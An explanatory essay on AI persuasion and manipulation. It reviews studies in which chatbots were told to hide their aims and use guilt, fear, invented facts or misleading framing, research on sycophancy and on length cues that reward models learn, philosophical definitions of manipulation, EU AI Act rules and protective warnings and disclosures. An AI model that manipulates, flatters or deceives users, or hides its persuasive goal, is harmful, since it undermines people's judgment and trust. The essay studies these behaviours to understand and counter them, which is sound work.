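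On some tasks, an answer's length is a very good sign of whether it is correct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on a set of maths problems, and length alone separated right from wrong answers with scores of 84% to 93% on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. But in mathematics the shorter answer is often the right one. Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025) had models solve the same problem several times and found that the shortest chains of reasoning were the most likely to be correct. A rater who rewards length as a sign of care would then be rewarding the wrong answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also found that length was the least portable of the signals it measured, so a rule that works on one kind of question may fail on another.

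The link between confidence and accuracy is more consistent in direction but weaker. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own confidence, and higher ratings went with more correct answers after controlling for length. But the ratings explained only one or two percentage points more of the variation. A confident *tone* is presumably an even weaker sign of accuracy if training has rewarded it whether or not the answers were correct.

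### How well the corrections work

Some corrections adjust the scores, some adjust the reward model, and others adjust the chatbot itself. Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) adjusted the scores in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an AI grader compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They estimated which answer the grader would have preferred if both had been equally long. Before the correction, telling a model to write at length instead of briefly could nearly triple its win rate. Afterwards, this instruction made much less difference, and AlpacaEval's rankings matched LMArena's more closely.

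Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on extra pairs of answers in which the one with more padding, jargon or flattery was worse. This brought its preferences somewhat closer to people's without lowering its score on a general test. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had cut sycophantic replies by more than half with GPT-5, though it measured this with its own test.

| Correction | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
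|---|---|---|---|
| Length adjustment in AlpacaEval | One model's win rate, told to be brief or wordy | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Extra training pairs for a reward model | Disagreement with human preferences | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Changes to GPT-5 | Sycophantic replies in OpenAI's test | 14.5% | Under 6% |

The adjustment to AlpacaEval changes only the test, so it helps users only if developers respond to the new rankings. The retrained reward model still disagreed with people in about a third of cases, although people's preferences are an imperfect guide to quality.

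For mathematics and programming, developers can often have a computer check the answer instead of relying on raters. A wrong solution then gets no reward, however well it reads. But no program can check advice about a quarrel or a summary of a political dispute, so developers still depend on someone's judgment for these.

Steyvers and colleagues tried to make an AI's manner informative by selecting the cases in their data where the model's stated confidence matched its internal probability. In those cases, people were much better at judging how far to trust each answer. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because knowing that the model is probably wrong doesn't reveal which other option is right.

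## When does using such cues count as manipulation, and how is it measured?

Training can teach a chatbot to sound more trustworthy than it is, even if nobody intends it. Whether such a chatbot manipulates its users depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers disagree about. They typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but many kinds of influence are neither. Robert Noggle surveys the main accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026).

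### Four accounts and a hard case for each

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. A subliminal message urging people to drink Coke would be a clear example if such messages worked as films portray them. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is harder to classify, because it works on a smoker's feelings and may tell him nothing new, yet doesn't seem manipulative. Sunstein can reply that the smoker can still reflect, but then the classification depends on how much reflection is "sufficient". In a 2025 book he doubts that any precise definition captures the everyday concept, and argues that an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

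In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits framing effects well, since people rarely notice them, but it fits nagging badly. When a teenager pesters her parents for a new phone, many people would call it manipulative, even though her parents know exactly what she is doing and why.

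In 1996, Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. This account doesn't cover a friend who threatens to end the friendship and means it, because the threat creates a true belief and an appropriate worry. Noggle has since widened his account to cover such pressure, and now counts as manipulation any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against one's own better judgment.

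Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) that manipulation is careless influence and need not be hidden. A manipulator picks a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* takes its test case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, who describes a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects this to win her the election. On Klenk's account, she is still manipulating the voters. But a sincere rival could give the same speech, and his audience would hear the same reasons. Klenk's account therefore judges the persuader and reveals little about whether the audience's opinions moved too far.

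### One true summary

Suppose a town closes a street to cars for a trial year. Of its 100 shops, 80 keep or increase their sales and 20 sell less. A resident asks a chatbot for the results, and it replies that four in five shops kept or increased their sales. It could just as truthfully have replied that one in five lost sales. The company that runs the chatbot supports the closure and has instructed it to use the favourable wording.

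The four accounts lead to different verdicts on this case, some of which depend on details the resident can't see. In one version, the company sincerely believes the favourable wording gives the fairest picture, but doesn't disclose its instruction. In another, it labels the summary as advocacy, but chose the wording only because it raised support most in tests.

| Account | Sincere but undisclosed | Disclosed but chosen for its effect |
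|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reflection (Sunstein) | Depends on how far she thinks the figure through | The same |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, if her response to the wording is a weakness | Probably not |
| Faulty attitudes (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the company thinks the wording misleads |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes |

Susser and his co-authors reach nearly the opposite verdicts to Klenk's. The accounts also require different evidence. An investigator would need to know what the resident noticed to apply one, and how the company chose its words to apply another. Measuring how far her opinion moved would not show whether she was manipulated under any of the accounts.

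Sometimes no person chose the wording, because the model learned it from raters' preferences during training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses to such cases. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that the system manipulates anyone, or say that the system manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care to prevent it, which is close to Klenk's view.

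### Google DeepMind's definition

Developers need a definition of manipulation they can apply to what a model writes. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) proposed one for Google DeepMind in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define both rational persuasion and manipulation as outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs do this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions.

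The summary of the street trial could meet both definitions, because it states a relevant fact in words that exploit a bias. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. The part about autonomy is disputed too. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated.

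El-Sayed and colleagues also separate the harm done by the process of persuasion from the harm done by its outcome. Manipulation wrongs a person by interfering with her reasoning, even if it fails or happens to benefit her. Rational persuasion doesn't wrong her in this way, but it can still cause harm. For example, someone might use good arguments to convince a babysitter to serve a child a nutritious meal, when neither the persuader nor the babysitter knows the child is allergic to it.

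### Counting cues and measuring influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the process and the outcome of manipulation separately. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They covered public policy, investment and health supplements, using fictitious funds and supplements.

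The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group read cards that favoured one side. A second group had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group talked with a model that also had instructions to use manipulative cues.

The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or disparaging an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model that wrote them had been told to use the cues, and in 8.8% when that model had been given only the goal.

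These counts are less certain than they look. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. Experts who labelled a few of the difficult replies barely agreed with it (an alpha of 0.15, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement). More importantly, none of the eight cues covers the choice between equivalent wordings, so a model that always said "four in five shops kept their sales" would score zero.

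Akbulut and colleagues measured outcomes by recording people's positions on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They also tested whether people would act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The table uses the researchers' counts to show how many of those who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
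| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Using more cues did not reliably increase influence. The researchers compared the two AI conditions on four outcomes for each topic, and only three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. They counted cues only for public policy. On that topic, the share of replies with cues more than tripled when the AI was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. A modest effect could still exist, because the three-point gap in the table has a margin of error of about six points.

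People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade. No cue was significantly correlated with what people did.

The difference in effect between talking with the AI and reading the cards doesn't measure manipulation either, since a conversation also gives people more information and answers their questions. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. Some actions shifted along with opinions. About 40% of people agreed to sign a petition supporting the model's position after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 34% after reading the cards. Donations did not change significantly.

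Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. But these comparisons pooled all three conditions, including the cards, so the differences may just reflect how readily people in each country change an answer or sign a petition.

### Eight ways to deceive

In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested deceptive strategies one at a time. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write short arguments on ten relatively unpolarised topics, such as lab-grown meat and drone registration. Each of 602 people read ten arguments, half against their existing view, and rated their agreement on a seven-point scale before and after each one. Eight groups of about 60 people saw one strategy each, a ninth saw several combined, and a control group read only factual arguments.

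| Strategy | What the argument does |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects them misleadingly |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and demands that opponents disprove it |
| Authority misuse | Invents or misuses expert support |
| Topic manipulation | Attacks a distorted version of the other side, or the person |
| Logical fallacies | Draws conclusions that don't follow |
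| Emotional manipulation | Replaces reasons with fear, pity or hope |
| Appeal to social norms | Relies on what most people think or do |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words, metaphors and emphasis |

Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation beat the factual arguments, and only among people who initially held the opposing view. In those cases, information manipulation moved opinions in the intended direction 69.7% of the time and uncertainty exploitation 57.3%. Manipulative framing, the strategy most similar to cues that change only the wording, had no significant advantage over the factual arguments. It had less effect on people who scored well on three questions with tempting wrong answers.

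The levers study found no such gain from invented facts, but its test barely increased the share of false claims. Yeo and colleagues, by contrast, built whole arguments around false claims. A writer who can invent statistics can make a stronger case than one limited to real ones. If readers couldn't spot the inventions, their only mistake may have been trusting the source.

Uncertainty exploitation is a better example of overpersuasion, because failing to disprove a claim is not evidence for it. Some readers also changed their opinions after rejecting the invented evidence. Yeo and colleagues asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One doubted the figures but found the general story plausible, and moved from firmly opposing a ban on petrol cars to being neutral. The experiment had only ten interviews and about 60 people per strategy, so it is better at identifying the strongest strategies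 than at ruling out small effects of the others.

### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
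3. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. The guidelines allow lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Under them, a technique can count as manipulative even if the system learned it in training and nobody intended it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban depends on harmful outcomes, whereas their own evaluation also counts attempts that fail.

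The biased autocomplete tool that shifted opinions on standardised testing would probably fall outside the ban. Its suggestions were visible, so they were not subliminal, but a company that secretly slanted them might still meet the first condition. The second condition is harder to meet, because participants changed an opinion by half a point, which is not yet a decision, and the arguments in the suggestions may have informed them as well as swayed them. The third is almost certainly not met, because a student essay on testing causes no significant harm.

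A similar tool could be illegal in another setting. Suppose a form asks people why they want to move their pension, and its suggestions steer them towards a risky fund that pays the tool's owner a commission. If people lose much of their savings, all three conditions could be met. This would still be hard to prove, because a randomised experiment can show that the slanted suggestions changed some decisions, but not whose. It helps that the law covers harm that is "reasonably likely", because regulators need not wait until a particular person has been harmed. It is less clear whether a changed vote would count as significant harm.

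### What developers tell their models

Developers' own rules go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including through psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. It also forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, but allows political persuasion aimed at a general audience.

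The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also counts creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing as deception. Claude should suspect manipulation if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it would expect the person to be upset on finding out. Writing a one-sided essay at a user's request doesn't break the honesty rules, because the user knows the essay isn't Claude's own view.

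A model that slanted the street summary on its own initiative would violate both companies' rules, although nobody would have broken Article 5. But these rules describe how the models should behave, and both the model and its developer may fail to notice a slant that comes from training.

The companies' frameworks for severe risks deal with a different problem. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from its equivalent framework in April 2025 and now addresses it through the Model Spec and its usage policies.

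### When no wording is neutral

A surgeon explaining the risks of an operation can say that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing the more helpful wording can't be manipulative, since any wording sways the patient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door. The example shows that deliberate influence isn't justified just because some influence is unavoidable. But it doesn't help the surgeon decide what to say, because the surgeon has to choose some wording, whereas Jones can at least try to stand still.

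Philosophers have proposed several criteria that could guide her:

- Jason Hanna's concern is non-rational influence that makes a person's deliberation worse. This needs a baseline, because each wording might distort the decision as much as the other, only in the opposite direction.
- Keith Dowding would limit persuaders to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A surgeon who thinks the two sentences give the same reason could not exploit the difference between them. One who finds "90% survive" reassuring herself could use it in good faith, and both she and the patient might be mistaken.
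- Gorin objects to influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A surgeon fails this test if she quotes survival whenever she wants to operate and deaths whenever she doesn't, because her words then follow her wishes.
- Massimo Renzo objects to interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her own reasons. This includes getting her to do the right thing for the wrong reason, so a successful operation would not excuse the surgeon.

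The encyclopedia adds that accounts based on reasons must specify which reasons count, such as those a person recognises or those she actually has.

Gorin's criterion is the easiest to turn into a rule: a speaker's wording shouldn't depend on the answer they want. The surgeon could quote survival rates for every option, including no operation, regardless of which she prefers. The patient then couldn't infer her preference from the wording, and could compare the options on the same measure. She can state any preference as advice. Levy defends nudges as implicit recommendations, but the patient can question an explicit one more easily.

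The rule works less well for emphasis framing, because a summary has to leave things out. The company in the street example could use the same format for schemes it supports and those it opposes, always reporting both the shops that lost sales and those that didn't. But someone would still have to judge whether noise, deliveries or disabled parking matter enough to the residents to be included.

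## What protects people from being moved by irrelevant cues?

The simplest way to make people less susceptible to a cue in wording is to show them both wordings. Druckman removed the framing effect in the disease problem this way, and DeKay's complete descriptions cut it from 24 points to 10. But a seller who profits from one wording has no reason to supply the other.

People can partly protect themselves by considering the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies that suggested opposite answers about whether it deters murder. Students tended to think the study that agreed with them was better, and they became more convinced of their views. Asking them to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider, at each step, whether they would have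 judged the study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested a similar instruction against anchors. They asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who heard the high price gave estimates about 1,040 marks higher, on average, than those who heard the low one. The gap fell to about 350 marks when the experts first had to say what counted against the price they had heard.

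The evidence for asking people for reasons before they choose is less consistent. Sammy Almashat and colleagues (2008) gave 102 students three medical scenarios. The wording affected choices in two of them, but not among students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003) found that asking people to justify their choices didn't protect them. The first study was also small. If its students were in four equal groups, one for each wording with and without the lists, the margin of error for the difference in choices between wordings would be about 28 percentage points, as large as the framing effect in big replications.

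Pollsters randomise the order of questions, which adjusts the overall result but doesn't protect any respondent from being influenced by the order. In the 1948 experiment on Communist reporters, a random order would have put support for admitting them at about 54.5%, halfway between the results for the two orders. That average isn't necessarily the public's true opinion, but a pollster who uses the same mix of orders every year can still compare the years.

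### Learning that an AI wrote the message

A newer proposal is to tell people when an AI has written what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each person read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as importing drugs or letting colleges pay student athletes. One group was told that the message was "information generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", a second was told that it came from "a policy expert", and a third was not told who wrote it.

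Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label gave most readers new information. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed it. Yet it had no detectable effect on persuasion. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label plausibly weakened the messages by at most about 18%. People who saw it didn't judge the messages less accurate either. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer label could have a different effect.

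Labels do more against misleading images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. In the first, a label that mentioned only AI lowered belief by 0.14. This fits Bayes' rule, because a realistic image is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas the strength of an argument about drug prices depends mostly on its facts, whoever wrote it.

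### Learning what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. It used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with the information prompt from the levers study and orders to hide its goal. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

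- The control group saw no notice.
- The label group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, then a banner throughout the chat: "AI-generated content — you are chatting with an AI chatbot."
- The disclosure group saw the same card with an extra box: "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." Below it they could read the position the chatbot would defend, its instructions, and a note that it had orders not to reveal its aim. Their banner repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

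Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and 13.1 in the label group, but by only 6.3 in the disclosure group. The researchers ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. In this case the label added no new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked with an AI.

People in the disclosure group reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads and found it colder and more manipulative, but they didn't cut the conversation short. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties against it.

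The disclosure covered the chatbot's purpose, its method and its instructions to hide that purpose, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Some people may have objected to the secrecy more than to the attempt to persuade them. AI had also been relatively persuasive on these 60 issues in the levers study, so disclosure could reduce persuasion by fewer points on a typical issue.

A general warning can apparently work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026, not yet peer reviewed) reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against their initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if they were close to neutral.

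Before the chat, some people read a warning that large language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced". They also read that the models may have motives beyond giving accurate information, "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning, plus a statement that "the AI was instructed to persuade you" to agree or disagree with the question at issue.

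Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The percentage depends on how the results are pooled, however. In points on a 0 to 100 scale, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06, about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 points without a warning. This calculation weights the topics differently from the first. Some of the 8.42 points may also be change that no warning could prevent, because people with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones the second time, even without being persuaded.

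### Why the warnings about autocomplete failed

In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, warnings before or after writing did not significantly reduce the shift. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) helps to compare possible reasons for the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six common economic misconceptions, such as the belief that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists and not to invent evidence.

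The researchers told some people that AI systems can be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Others read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also described donations or remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with the general notice or no warning.

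| What people read | Experiment | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An expert AI wrote this message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected |
| You are chatting with an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| This chatbot has instructions to change your opinion | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half as much |
| AI models may have motives and can persuade or manipulate | Orchinik and Rand | 46% less |
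| The AI's training data favours the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% less, or 28% with the details about Altman |
| The autocomplete tool is biased | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | No significant reduction |

A lack of detail in the warnings is unlikely to explain the autocomplete result, since the researchers told people that the tool in front of them was biased, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points and a specific one by 3.50, with no significant difference between them. However, each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so a specific warning could still be noticeably better.

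A second possibility is that people resist when they learn of a motive. The two most effective warnings in the table both mention the goal of persuading. The autocomplete researchers took inspiration for theirs from warnings in real AI applications, according to Unsung's blog post *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, and those tend to mention mistakes. A mistake could favour either side, unlike a persuader's choice of facts.

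The partisan warnings complicate this explanation, because the milder one said the AI might show the slant "inadvertently" and still reduced persuasion by 23%. Perhaps a reason to think the AI leans against them is enough to make people resist it, even if nobody intended the slant. Someone who reads only that a tool is "biased" may assume that the bias is minor or that she will notice it.

The third possibility is that a warning helps people only if they can use it to argue back. After the stronger partisan warning, people wrote longer and more argumentative replies, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure group reported more counterarguments. Autocomplete gives people no opponent to answer, and the biased phrase appears as the next part of their own sentence. Waldron's article quotes Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, as saying of the group's earlier experiment that co-writing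 "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". But people who accepted none of the suggested words still shifted, even though refusing every suggestion is also a way of resisting.

The evidence therefore counts against the first explanation more than the other two. Researchers could test between those two by showing Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure to people using a biased autocomplete tool. If the disclosure reduced the shift in their opinions, the earlier warnings probably failed because they left out the motive. If it didn't, the act of writing would be the more likely reason.

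### Better judgment or just less trust?

A remedy that makes people resist everything would reduce overpersuasion and also stop them from learning. What matters is discernment, which a simple difference can measure:

discernment = shift after sound messages − shift after unsound messages

Suppose sound arguments move people by 12 points and unsound ones by 8. A warning that halves both shifts leaves 6 and 4, so discernment, the difference between the two, falls from 4 points to 2. A better remedy would reduce only the shift from unsound arguments.

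None of the warning experiments measured both. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the average shift fell from 12.6 points to 6.3 with the disclosure. If the facts in the conversations justified a shift of 3 points, the disclosure left people closer to the right place. If they justified 10, people went from shifting 2.6 points too far to shifting 3.7 points too little. People who know that a chatbot picked its facts to persuade them have good reason to discount what it says somewhat, but nobody knows by how much.

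The economics experiment shows the possible downside of warnings more directly, because the AI was arguing for the experts' view. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% fully reversed their opinion without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. That warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots (d = −0.10) and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20). Its statements about Altman were all true, but it was close to an irrelevant cue itself, because his donations had no bearing on whether the economics was right.

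Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in generative AI after the warning. They estimated a fall of 0.83 points out of 100, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 2.35. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people who were warned can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Someone can trust AI in general as much as before and still dismiss accurate claims in the conversation she has just had. They say future work should test the warning on persuasion that benefits people.

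Labels can also make people doubt true content. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels only on misleading images, but they cite research in which an AI label on news headlines made readers doubt both true and false ones, because they assumed an AI had made up the whole story.

The older remedies look better on this measure. Showing people both wordings gives them more information and no reason to distrust the speaker. Considering the opposite made students judge the two death-penalty studies more even-handedly. The students became more consistent, but the experiment had no right answer, so it couldn't show whether they became more accurate.

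### Changing the system instead of the user

Developers could also try to remove slant from a text before anyone reads it. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used an automated check to compare the tone of 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews with the tone of their AI summaries. They also tested 18 methods for reducing changes of tone and other faults.

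The gains were small. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, changed the tone of 14.5% of the product reviews it summarized. Making negative words less likely lowered this to 13.6%, or nine fewer reviews per 1,000, but the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. When told to be an "unbiased summarizer", the model changed the tone in 15.2% of reviews, slightly more often than it did without either change.

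The check may be more useful than these fixes, because a developer could rewrite any summary that fails it. But the check would still miss a summary that keeps a review's overall tone and drops the one complaint a buyer needed to know about. The researchers tested these methods only on the models' output, so it is unclear whether they would help readers make better decisions.

Hearing the opposing case has helped people judge questions that have a right answer. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about stories they could not read in full. Some judges heard from one human expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others heard two experts argue for opposite answers. The judges were right 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models do the arguing, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with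 60% without any arguments. The benefit may be smaller in politics, where no text can settle a dispute about values.

An experiment with people has also tested limiting length. An AI held to human length and speed was no more persuasive than coached debaters, but it made only about a third as many claims. The experiment did not measure whether people became better at telling good claims from bad.

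Finally, people can check an AI's answers outside the conversation. Professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites by leaving them and consulting other sources. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) taught this habit to American high-school students in six lessons, and the students became better at judging online sources. But Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, partly because the searches turned up other unreliable sites. Checking facts one at a time may also miss what a slanted summary leaves out, since every fact in the summary can be true.

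### What Article 50 requires

European law relies mainly on labels. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that computers can detect. Those who use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose that the content is AI-generated. Those who use it to produce published text on matters of public interest must do the same, unless someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

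Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the duty to inform chatbot users has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but not this duty.

All of these duties concern the AI's involvement or the origin of its content, and none requires disclosure of a system's purpose. The company that told its chatbot to describe a street closure favourably could comply by displaying an "AI generated" badge, the kind of notice that made no detectable difference in the July experiment. Article 5 might cover a hidden purpose, but only in severe cases that meet all its conditions.

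Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not govern chatbots. Those rules require an advertisement to carry a label and name its sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target the advertisement, people must also be told the main reasons they were shown it. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to disclose any instruction to persuade. Regulators would have to audit these disclosures because a company could misreport its aims. People might also stop noticing the disclosures if they saw them every day. The rule would not cover a slant that a model acquired in training, because there would be no instruction to disclose.
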